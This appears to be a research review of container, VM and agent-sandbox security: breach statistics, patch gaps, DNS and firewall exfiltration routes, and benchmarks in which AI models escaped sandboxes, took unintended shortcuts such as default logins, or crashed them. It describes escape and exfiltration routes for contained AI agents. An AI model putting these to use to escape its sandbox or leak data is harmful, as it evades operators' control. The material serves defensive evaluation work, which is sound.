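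The *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025) from Wiz, a security company, drew on data from more than 200,000 cloud accounts. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, 81% of clusters still used an outdated method of controlling who could log in. New clusters faced their first attack attempt within 28 minutes on Amazon's service and 18 minutes on Microsoft's, so operators who plan to tighten the settings later may be too late. However, the number of publicly reachable pods with severe vulnerabilities had halved since Wiz's previous report.

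Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined thousands of customers of the company's monitoring and security products, mostly with data from September 2026. Among Amazon cloud user accounts, 30% had an access key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. If such a key leaks from a container, the thief can use it until someone revokes it. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations had AI services or agents with excessive permissions.

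Opinion surveys are the weakest evidence, though their figures are the most alarming. Red Hat (2026), which sells Kubernetes software and security tools, reported that 97% of organisations had experienced a cloud security incident in the past year. In its full report, *The state of cloud-native security* (2026), 78% reported misconfigured infrastructure or services. Respondents may count anything from a failed scan to a stolen database as an incident, so these answers can't be compared with Wiz's or Datadog's measurements.

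### How attackers got in

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) gives two different sets of figures for the second half of 2025. In a sample of incidents on Google's cloud, attackers entered through flaws in customers' software in 44.5% of cases, weak or missing credentials in 27.2%, misconfiguration in 21% and exposed control interfaces in 4.9%. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated intrusions across the major clouds and online business software, and attributed 83% to identity problems, such as stolen passwords and deceived help-desk staff, 7% to misconfiguration and 2% to software flaws.

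The claim about settings therefore depends on what counts as a setting. If weak credentials and exposed interfaces count along with misconfiguration, settings accounted for about 53% of Google's incidents in the second half of the year, down from about 88% in the first, based on figures in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*. If only misconfiguration counts, the claim held in the first half, when misconfiguration accounted for 29.4% of incidents and software flaws for 2.9%, but failed in the second. The evidence that attackers rarely need a novel exploit is much stronger, because even the software attacks mainly used flaws that were already public.

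Neither set of figures counts escapes. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password and copies a database has not broken an isolation boundary, and few incident reports record whether the affected system ran in a container. Misconfigurations seldom receive CVE numbers because they are not flaws in the software. Researchers can therefore count the known kernel flaws that allow escapes, but they have no similar list of containers that operators left exposed.

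### Criminal campaigns

In 2018, criminals mined cryptocurrency in Tesla's Kubernetes clusters after finding a control panel with no password, according to Vectra AI's *Kubernetes security explained*. In late 2025, attackers installed mining software on Google's cloud within about 48 hours after a flaw was disclosed in React, a popular tool for building websites. Miners need only processor time, so they often have no reason to escape from a container. These campaigns therefore show how easily criminals get into containers, but they are weak evidence of how well containers prevent attackers from getting out.

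The best documented case that also involved a breakout is a 2025 theft from a cryptocurrency company. Google's analysts attribute it with moderate confidence to UNC4899, a North Korean state group. The attackers persuaded a developer to download a fake open-source project, which the developer moved from a personal device to a work computer and ran. The attackers then used the developer's existing access to enter the company's cloud and changed its Kubernetes settings so that new pods would install a back door. They also made the company's software-delivery system write its tokens, one of which had very broad permissions, into log files.

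With that token, the attackers entered a privileged pod that managed the cluster's network and broke out of its container. Google's investigators think the attackers probably escaped without a kernel exploit. In another pod, the attackers found database passwords stored in plain text. They reset the passwords of several valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars.

Two of the dangerous settings, broad permissions and privileged mode, contributed to this theft. It is hard to tell how much the container boundary mattered, because Google Cloud describes a breakout but also writes that the attackers "mimicked the impact of a host-level escape" by abusing administrator rights. Someone with those rights could have reached much of the cluster without escaping a container.

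Other attackers steal credentials directly. According to Datadog, the Shai-Hulud malware family spreads through software packages and searches files, password stores and the metadata service for cloud keys. The security company GitGuardian found hundreds of cloud credentials in data that one version had leaked. In another attack, a malicious package stole a developer's GitHub token, which an intruder used to reach the victim's Amazon cloud account through a trusted connection between the two services. That connection had far more permissions than it needed, and the intruder became an administrator in less than 72 hours, then deleted production servers. Google Cloud's account of the attack mentions no container escape.

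### Failures on the provider's side

Customers can't correct a bad setting inside the cloud company's own systems. Palo Alto Networks' 2021 attack on Azure's container service reached other customers because of how Azure had set up Kubernetes. The attack began with an old runc flaw, which would have been much less serious if Azure had separated its customers' containers better.

Palo Alto's researchers later found a design weakness in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents. zabuqasem summarises their work in *Cracks in the Bedrock*. Each agent ran in its own microVM, but the metadata service didn't require a session token. An attacker who could trick an agent's web interface into fetching an address of their choice could obtain the agent's cloud credentials without breaking the microVM. This is less serious than the Azure case, because the summary doesn't describe access to other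 customers' agents.

### Ways out through the network

Few useful agents can work without a network, because they need to download packages, call AI models and send back results. Operators therefore permit some egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox. They may limit it to an allowlist of approved destinations or send it through a proxy, a server that makes requests on the sandbox's behalf. Code in the sandbox can misuse any of these connections even when the kernel and hypervisor work correctly. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, published by the cloud company Vercel, argues that bypassing network controls this way can be as serious as an escape. That seems right if the operator's main worry is stolen data, though the attacker still doesn't control the host.

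Operators most easily overlook DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A DNS server forwards a query for an unfamiliar name to whoever runs that domain, so a program can send data out by hiding it in the name it looks up. Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, tested a private Amazon network with no route to the internet. Programs inside it could still look up public names until Mikhalev added a DNS filter.

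Two sandbox products for AI agents allowed DNS queries despite their network restrictions. Amazon had advertised AgentCore's sandbox mode as completely isolated from external networks, but it answered DNS queries. Amazon decided not to issue a permanent fix, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. It changed the documentation instead and recommended a private network for stricter isolation. Mikhalev's test suggests that a private network may not be enough unless the customer also filters DNS. Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to DNS (OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026)). It also stopped enforcing a block on another protocol after a restart (OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026)).

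Docker's DNS gap received a CVE number, while Amazon treated its own as a documentation issue. CVE counts therefore depend partly on how each company describes its product.

Contained code can escape by taking over a service it is allowed to contact. A package mirror, for example, keeps copies of public software libraries and usually needs internet access to fetch them. Code that takes over the mirror gains that access too, as GitLab (2026) pointed out after OpenAI's agents broke through a package proxy. Operators who check only what data an allowed service might receive can miss this risk, which also depends on what the service can reach and how well its own software resists attack.

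Broad credentials cause a similar problem. If an agent holds a key that can write to any project on an approved website, a malicious instruction could make it publish private data there. The network filter would allow the connection because the site is approved. Anthropic lists broad credentials for approved sites among the known risks of its agent sandboxes.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

Vercel Sandbox runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM and filters its traffic with a firewall on the host, where the contained code can't change it. By default, the firewall permits all internet traffic. Vercel promised that if a customer set an allowlist, the firewall would block traffic to every domain not on it.

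Vercel's sandbox firewall normally checks only the website name that a program gives at the start of an encrypted connection. The company's documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, warns that a program can give an approved name and then request a different site inside the encrypted traffic. If both sites share the same servers, the request may reach the unapproved one. Many hosting companies reject such requests, and Vercel's customers can have the firewall decrypt and check traffic to selected sites. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own filter.

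Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that in October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed a different way around the allowlist. Code inside the sandbox sends a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When that server processes the certificate, it contacts a server the attacker controls and so passes on the stolen data. The sandbox communicates only with the approved server, so its firewall has no forbidden connection to block.

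Vercel's answer is known only through the startup AIR, whose co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but couldn't rule it out. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject, but the problem it describes is plausible and may affect other sandboxes, because the harmful request comes from a server that the customer chose to trust.

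Hoffman thought the flaw had existed for a long time. For two weeks from 18 August, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total for ways to break its sandbox, including up to $50,000 per report for bypassing the firewall. If Hoffman is right, the researchers either missed the flaw or reported it and Vercel had not found a fix by October.

Customers can limit the damage from such a leak. Vercel's firewall can add a password or key to a request after it leaves the microVM, so the contained code never holds the secret and can't send it elsewhere. The code can still misuse whatever access the key provides while the sandbox is running, and it can leak any private files it was given. To protect those files, Vercel recommends downloading what the task needs first, then cutting off all network access, including DNS, before the untrusted code starts. That works for a program that analyses a fixed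 set of data, but not for an agent that must keep calling an AI model over the internet.

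## Zero-day counts, exploit prices and patching delays

An operator who configures everything correctly is still exposed to flaws in the software itself, including those that only attackers know about and those whose fixes haven't arrived yet. Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, few of which appear to have been in hypervisors. Most of the growth in exploited flaws since then has come from n-days (flaws that are already publicly known), so an operator's patching speed now matters more.

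### Google's yearly counts

Charrier and colleagues counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Small differences between years mean little, because Google revises the totals. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) originally reported 97 for 2023 and a record 106 for 2021. Charrier and colleagues treat the 100 in 2023 as the record, so Google must have lowered its figure for 2021 or changed how it counts.

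Products for businesses accounted for 48% of the 2025 total, the highest share so far, and about half of those flaws were in security and networking equipment. Operating systems for computers and phones made up 44%, up from 33% in 2023. Browsers made up less than 10%.

Vendors had released patches for every flaw on the 2025 list. The count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, as well as flaws that attackers may have used before the fix but that Google can't confirm as zero-days. The flaw in Samsung's picture-scanning service is one of these unconfirmed cases, although two very similar flaws are on the list. Google attributed the attacks on only 42 of the 90 flaws it counted, and makers of commercial spyware were the largest group, according to SecurityWeek.

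### Few hypervisor and container flaws

Google's review has no category for hypervisors or containers. Charrier and colleagues mention VMware only in passing, as a company whose products attackers continue to exploit. The three ESXi flaws that Broadcom fixed in March 2025 would make up about 3% of the year's total if Google counted all of them. The review names no flaw in a container runtime, and it counts Linux kernel flaws under operating systems without recording whether an attacker could have used them from inside a container.

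These low numbers are weak evidence that hypervisors are hard to break, because many attackers attack them from the management side. Mandiant's yearly report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), describes ransomware groups that encrypted virtual machines' storage directly on the hypervisor. An attacker with administrator access to the hypervisor can do this without escaping from a virtual machine.

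### Zero-days in 2026

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The group found that attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month from January to August 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That makes about 88 in eight months, almost as many as in all of 2025. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reported 22 in August alone. Without August, the average would be between 9 and 10, so that one month accounts for about half of the increase.

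Exploited n-days grew faster than exploited zero-days. Mascellino reports 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, counting both kinds, up from 10.5 in 2025. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 7 n-days a month in 2026, up from 2.5 in 2025.

Other organisations' totals differ widely. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 495 in the first half of 2026 (Garrity 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). For the same period, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for its own catalogue and 82 for the US government's. VulnCheck includes flaws of any age if the first evidence of exploitation appeared in that period. A third of its entries are flaws in website management software, much of it WordPress add-ons, and have little to do with isolation.

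### What exploit brokers offer

Brokers buy zero-day exploits and sell them to governments and private organisations. Their published offers roughly indicate how difficult and valuable each kind of exploit is. SC Media reported the 2024 price list of Crowdfense, a broker based in Dubai. SecurityWeek reported the best-known offer for hypervisors, which a rival broker, Zerodium, announced in 2019.

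| Target | Broker and year | Highest published offer |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Crowdfense, 2024 | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | Crowdfense, 2024 | $5 million |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | Crowdfense, 2024 | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari | Crowdfense, 2024 | $3.5 million |
| Chrome | Crowdfense, 2024 | $3 million |
| ESXi or Hyper-V, from guest to host | Zerodium, 2019 | $500,000 |

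Crowdfense's ranking of exploits by price fits the technical record, since an attacker has to get past more boundaries to fully control a phone than to take over only its browser. According to SecurityWeek, the highest offer, up to $9 million, was for an exploit chain that arrives by text message and requires no action from the victim.

Comparing exploit prices between phones and hypervisors is much less reliable. In 2019 Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a phone exploit chain, six times Zerodium's price for a hypervisor escape. But police forces and spy agencies want to read people's phones, and fewer customers may need to break out of a virtual machine. Zerodium raised its price for an ESXi escape from $100,000 to $200,000 and then to $500,000 within a year. ESXi can't have become five times harder to attack in that time, so the increase probably reflected demand.

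These offers are also advertisements, and brokers don't have to publish what they pay. The Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top price for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand (SecurityWeek). Crowdfense set aside $30 million for its whole programme, which would buy only four iPhone exploits at the highest price.

Even so, Crowdfense's offer for Chrome was 12 times Google's maximum reward of $250,000 for a full chain. Part of the difference pays for secrecy, because the broker's customers can use an exploit only until Google fixes the flaw. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, says that faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened the useful life of exploits and increased brokers' risks. Quick patching may therefore make an exploit less valuable even when it doesn't make the flaw harder to find.

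### From a written fix to an updated machine

The patch gap starts when outsiders can see a fix. If a program is open source, anyone can read the fix once a developer adds it to the source code, but the maker still has to test and release the new version, and each machine has to install it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack machines that haven't installed the fix. HotHardware describes this as a particular problem for Chrome because its fixes become public right away.

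Google has shortened the release stage. Before Chrome 77, the patch gap averaged 35 days, according to TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure*. Google later released security fixes every two weeks, and every week from 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). In August 2026 it was testing two security updates a week, according to TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026). If developers finish fixes at random times, a fix waits on average half the interval between releases, which is three and a half days with weekly updates and less than two with twice-weekly ones. Testing and installation take more time. Google may also release an unscheduled update for critical flaws (Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ*).

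Chrome is a favourable case because Google controls every stage except the last. Companies that build browsers from Chrome's code have to prepare their own releases, and some businesses choose a slower update channel because they can't test a new version every two weeks. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* describes the two-week channel as the most secure choice for most business users.

Android fixes go through more steps to reach users. Many start with a chip maker or Google, and the phone's manufacturer then has to add them to its own version of Android. Charrier and colleagues saw attackers escape from Chrome on Android using flaws that were already public, so at least some targets had not yet received those fixes.

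Before a Linux server is patched, the kernel's developers must publish a fix, the server's distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Debian or Ubuntu) must prepare its own update, and the operator usually has to restart the host. In one test, an AI agent exploited a library that Debian had not yet patched. Some operators never complete the last step, so attackers could still use the 2022 cgroups flaw in June 2026. An average delay for Linux would hide these neglected machines, which attackers can exploit for longest.

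Operators can also miss a fix because the maker doesn't announce it. SonicWall, which makes remote-access equipment, fixed a serious flaw in March 2024 without giving it a CVE number. In late 2025 Google's analysts obtained an exploit chain that still relied on the flaw. A company that uses CVE notices to decide what to update wouldn't have known this fix was urgent.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

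Mandiant and VulnCheck publish the two main series on how quickly attackers exploit flaws, but they measure different things.

| Measure | Starting point | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, average time to exploitation | Release of the patch | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024, about −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck, median time to known exploitation | Publication of the CVE entry | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
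| VulnCheck, share exploited by the day of publication | Publication of the CVE entry | 23.6% in 2024, about 29% in 2025, 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |

A negative number in Mandiant's series means that attackers, on average, struck before a patch existed (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). The average must therefore include zero-days. Among the exploited flaws it studied for 2023, Mandiant counted 97 zero-days and 41 n-days (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). A few long-hidden flaws can greatly change such an average. One zero-day exploited for 200 days before its patch would cancel out 20 n-days exploited 10 days after their patches. The figure of −7 days is a poor measure of how long an operator has once a fix is out, so it doesn't mean that patching is useless.

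Figures for n-days alone are more useful for that purpose. Attackers exploited 12% of the n-days in Mandiant's 2023 data within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. An operator who took two weeks to install each fix would have been too late for more than a quarter of those n-days.

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck uses the CVE date as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. VulnCheck's median was much longer than Mandiant's average, partly because it includes old flaws that attackers only recently started using. The fall from 120 days to 80 suggests that attackers are getting faster. But the number of flaws they exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, so VulnCheck's data show no surge in very early attacks.

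### What AI has changed

AI has sharply increased the number of fixes. Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous two years of releases combined, according to HotHardware. Attackers can no longer use a fixed flaw against updated machines, but the published fix gives them information they can use against machines that haven't been updated.

Google's analysts say it is possible that attackers are using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. Attackers have also used AI to find new flaws. In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of attackers developing a zero-day exploit with AI, according to Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*.

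So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that defenders found with AI. Garrity identified 1,061 such flaws and found evidence of attacks on 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws, and concluded that the danger had been overhyped. However, the data ended in June, before the jump in zero-days in August, and evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public. Attackers can also move quickly when they want to exploit an AI-found flaw. An AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

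Flaws have become easier to find, but fixing and publishing them has not kept pace. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with Claude, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and others may be waiting for a fix. Operators who update within days will probably benefit from the additional searching, while those who take months may be worse off. Tenable (2026), drawing on Verizon's annual data breach report, describes a widening gap between disclosure and repair. CISA now tells US agencies to install the most urgent fixes in as little as three days.

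### How often a known escape is open

A simple calculation illustrates how much patching speed matters. Suppose that six flaws that let code escape from a particular sandbox become public each year, and that the operator takes 14 days to install each fix. The sandbox then has an average of 6 × 14 / 365 = 0.23 unpatched public flaws.

If the flaws appear at random and independently of one another, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The chance that none is open is e^−0.23, or about 79%, so at least one known escape is open about 21% of the time. Cutting the delay to two days reduces the average number open to 0.033 and the share of time with at least one open to about 3%.

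| Escape flaws made public each year | Share of time exposed, 14-day patching | Share of time exposed, 2-day patching |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 3% |
| 12 | 37% | 6% |
| 24 | 60% | 12% |

Six flaws a year is an illustrative figure, but it is plausible for containers. Researchers disclosed at least four kernel flaws that allow container escapes between April and August 2026, a pace of nearly ten a year. If AI doubles the number of flaws that become public, an operator can keep the same exposure by halving its patching delay.

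Discoveries of flaws aren't independent, because one often leads researchers to look for similar flaws. Dirty Frag appeared just over a week after Copy Fail, so with 14-day patching the two exposure periods would have overlapped. Such overlaps reduce the total time exposed but give an attacker more than one way out while they last. The calculation also treats every public flaw as immediately usable, although some take weeks to exploit and others need a feature that the operator has switched off.

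These percentages apply to an attacker who tries at one random moment. Code that stays inside a sandbox all year can wait for a flaw to appear, and at six flaws a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−6, or 99.8%. Patching within two days would give that code much less time to exploit each flaw, but the code would still get several chances a year.

The calculation leaves out flaws that the public doesn't know about. GhostLock was in Linux for 15 years and Januscape for 16. During that time, an attacker who had found either one could have used it on a vulnerable host even if every available update was installed.

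## Tests of AI models against containers and virtual machines

A flaw that has gone unnoticed for 15 years is more dangerous if an AI model inside the sandbox can find it unaided. Researchers have tested AI models on three abilities an escape might require: exploiting a misconfiguration, exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one. In tests published in 2026, the best models succeeded in exploiting misconfigurations almost every time, and one of them also succeeded in most runs that required exploiting a known flaw. The ability to find new flaws is harder to measure, but one model combined several new flaws to escape an ordinary virtual machine, though it failed to escape from Firecracker.

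### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench comes from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It places a model in a container, and the model's task is to read a file on the machine running the container. That machine is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still can't reach the researchers' real servers. The model can run commands and submit an answer, and it has network access but no search tool. Marchand and colleagues tell the model to escape, but not which weakness they have planted.

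Eight of the 18 tasks involve only dangerous settings, such as privileged mode, an exposed Docker control socket or excessive Kubernetes permissions. The other ten contain flaws that became public between 2016 and 2024, including Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and two of the runc flaws. A security expert rated each task from level 1 (under ten minutes for a specialist) to level 5 (one to two hours). AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* adds that the institute keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests.

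The researchers first ran nine models five times on each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per run. The two best, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in about half their runs. They succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2 and about 40% of the time at level 3, but the researchers reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18% of runs. Many runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

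### Misconfigurations and known flaws

The researchers later also tested several newer models that came out within two months of publication, with 100 million tokens per run. Splitting the completed runs by type of weakness shows where the newer models improved.

| Model | Tokens per run | Escapes using a misconfiguration | Escapes using a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 (98%) | 5 of 49 (10%) |
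| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 (100%) | 6 of 46 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 (100%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 37 of 37 (100%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 (90%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 (98%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |

The best of the first models could already exploit the misconfigurations reliably, so nearly all the improvement was in exploiting known flaws. The larger token budget probably explains some of it, because success rates rose steadily as the researchers allowed more tokens. But the budget can't explain why Mythos Preview did much better than the other three newer models, which had the same token limit.

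Marchand and colleagues give Opus 4.5 two overall scores, 0.49 and 56%, without explaining the difference. The first is the share of planned runs that succeeded, 44 of 90. The second matches the share of tasks the model solved at least once, 10 of 18. Their updated results include a third score, 0.52, which fits 44 successes in the 84 runs that counted as complete. These results also list two escapes by Opus 4.5 on one level 5 task, although the text still reports none at that level.

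Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, and it was the only model to solve either of the two tasks at level 4. It succeeded in only 30% of runs at that level, compared with 87% at level 5, which is rated harder. The ratings estimate how long a human specialist would need, which may not reflect how difficult a task is for a model. All the tasks use known exploits, so the models may also have learned some of the solutions in training.

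### Crashes, shortcuts and refusals

Mythos Preview broke its sandbox in all 14 of its failed runs, typically about a sixth of the way through. Other models also broke their sandboxes, and the newer ones did so in 47% to 65% of their failed runs. Some failed kernel exploits froze the whole virtual machine. In other cases, the model damaged the container's software or deleted a file it needed.

These crashes make the scores harder to interpret. A model that could restart the sandbox and try again might have escaped more often. In a real system, though, a crash would interrupt the attack and might alert the operator, so an agent that crashes its sandbox in one run out of six would have trouble staying hidden.

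The researchers also found that models could solve some tasks in unintended ways. During development, two models logged in to the virtual machine with its makers' published default credentials. Another model ignored a complicated kernel flaw and used an easier one in the same old kernel. Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW to solve a different task, though it never solved the Dirty COW task itself. The researchers closed these routes, but even security specialists had left four of them open, which is a warning for operators.

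A low score doesn't always mean low ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, well below the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failed runs it stopped trying before it ran out of tokens. Some models refused to continue on policy grounds. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present doubled its success on the harder tasks, so part of its difficulty was finding the flaw rather than exploiting it. GPT-5 hardly improved with the same help.

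The benchmark differs from normal use in its planted weaknesses, its lack of monitoring and its instructions, which described an authorised security exercise in which the model should do anything necessary to escape. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would try to escape without being told to. Marchand and colleagues saw no model discover a new container or kernel flaw. They concluded from the first tests that properly configured, up-to-date containers were still suitable for the models of the time, but advised developers to treat plain Docker as insufficient by default.

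### ExploitGym

SandboxEscapeBench covers only ten known flaws, all of which already had published exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 real flaws, many of which had no public exploit. For each flaw, the model received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to develop an exploit that ran unauthorized code. The researchers withheld the fix and had the safety filters switched off. A second AI model checked that each exploit used the intended flaw.

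Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did best, with 157 and 120 successes. The researchers then turned on standard defences, such as placing code at unpredictable memory addresses, and repeated the tasks the models had solved.

| Target | Flaws tested | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
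| V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |

The kernel results are the most relevant to containers. The model started in a sandbox that restricted its capabilities and namespaces, much as a container would, and it had to take over the kernel to reach the secret. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one of these tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that other processes keep changing the kernel's memory, that many flaws depend on precise timing and that a small difference in configuration can break an exploit. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel tasks, although Mythos Preview had the highest total across all the tests.

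The V8 results are weaker evidence about browser escapes, because the researchers tested the engine alone, without Chrome's renderer sandbox. They did turn on defences including the V8 heap sandbox, and Mythos Preview still produced 17 exploits. The agents bypassed the heap sandbox with published techniques. Some of the flaws also came from reports of heap sandbox violations, which would have helped the models.

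Defences stopped most of the exploits, but these numbers probably underestimate what the models could do with more time. Given six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Different models also solved different tasks, and together they solved 239. An attacker who runs several models needs only one of them to succeed.

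Most customers couldn't have reproduced these results with the same models. When the researchers restored OpenAI's normal safety filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the model before its first action in 88% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than exploring the system. However, these attempts were easy to recognise because the instructions openly asked for an exploit. An agent that began looking for a way out during ordinary work might be harder to detect.

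### Turning fixes into exploits

Anthropic tested a task closer to what attackers do during a patch gap. It gave Mythos Preview recent security fixes and asked it to work out the flaws and exploit them. Anthropic reports that the model turned 18 Firefox fixes into eight exploits that ran code, and 21 Windows kernel fixes into eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. The model built the Windows exploits even though Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code.

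Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview's first working demonstration against Windows took 31 minutes and its slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours. Mythos Preview could crash Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws. Anthropic had chosen flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so Mythos Preview can't have been repeating memorised exploits. This makes the test stronger evidence of skill than SandboxEscapeBench. At these speeds, an operator who installs updates within two days might still be too slow for some flaws.

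Neither set of exploits is necessarily a sandbox escape. An attacker who runs code in Firefox usually controls only a sandboxed process, and the Windows exploits started from an ordinary user account, which has more access than a browser's renderer. An attacker would have to combine the two kinds or adapt the Windows exploits to work from inside the sandbox.

ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures progress on known V8 flaws in more detail, awarding credit in five steps up to running any command the attacker wants. Mythos Preview finished far ahead of GPT-5.5, with occasional hints from a human, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Much of this gap did not appear in earlier tests because both models scored close to the maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities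 overhyped?*

### Finding new flaws

ExploitGym also produced some evidence of the third ability, though it wasn't designed to measure it. Mythos Preview obtained the secret through a flaw other than the one it had been told to use in 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the assigned one. In a few cases it dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another, sometimes with fuzzing. Many of the programs were old versions, so some of these flaws may already have been public.

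Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes several Linux flaws, found by Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own searches, that could give a user with no special permissions complete control of the machine. Few of the kernel flaws were much use alone, but Anthropic's researchers counted nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two to four flaws into a working kernel exploit. They don't seem to have tested these exploits from inside a container, but any that work there would defeat even a carefully configured one.

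The model had less success against a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs a virtual machine and simulates its devices. It found a flaw in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a malicious guest write outside the permitted part of the host program's memory, but the model couldn't turn it into a working exploit, according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Anthropic didn't name the product, but it reported a Firecracker flaw of the same class to Amazon, and the two may be the same flaw.

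This failure is informative because exploitation was otherwise the model's main strength. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that their greatest worry at Anthropic was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into useful attack steps and join those steps into a complete attack. That was one of the main reasons the company gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it to everyone.

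### Three attacks on a QEMU/KVM machine

The best public test against a complete virtual machine came in August 2026. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model trained for security research, and asked it to break out of a QEMU/KVM machine and read a file on the host, a Linux computer used for development. The model worked for about 12 hours with very little human help apart from restarts when the host froze.

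The first attack used Januscape, the flaw in KVM's handling of nested virtualisation that Hyunwoo Kim had made public a few weeks earlier. The agent wrote its own exploit, but the host froze before the exploit gained access to anything. Dinaburg counts this as an escape and is certain that the agent would have succeeded with more work. That seems likely, since Kim's own exploit worked, but in this test the agent's exploit only crashed the host.

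Dinaburg then installed all the kernel updates available for Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security fixes. The agent next attacked libslirp, a library that connects a virtual machine to the network. Debian 12's copy contained a publicly known flaw and lacked the fix for a second. Nobody had labelled that fix as a security issue, so an operator who watched only for CVE notices would have known about only the first flaw. Combining the two flaws let the agent read and change the host's memory and escape.

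For the third attack, Dinaburg built the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp and left out unnecessary features. The agent first tried the host's printing service, but AppArmor blocked the attack. It also tried to read the host's memory through flaws in the processor, but this was too unreliable. It then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their libraries for bugs and combined four bugs into a reliable escape.

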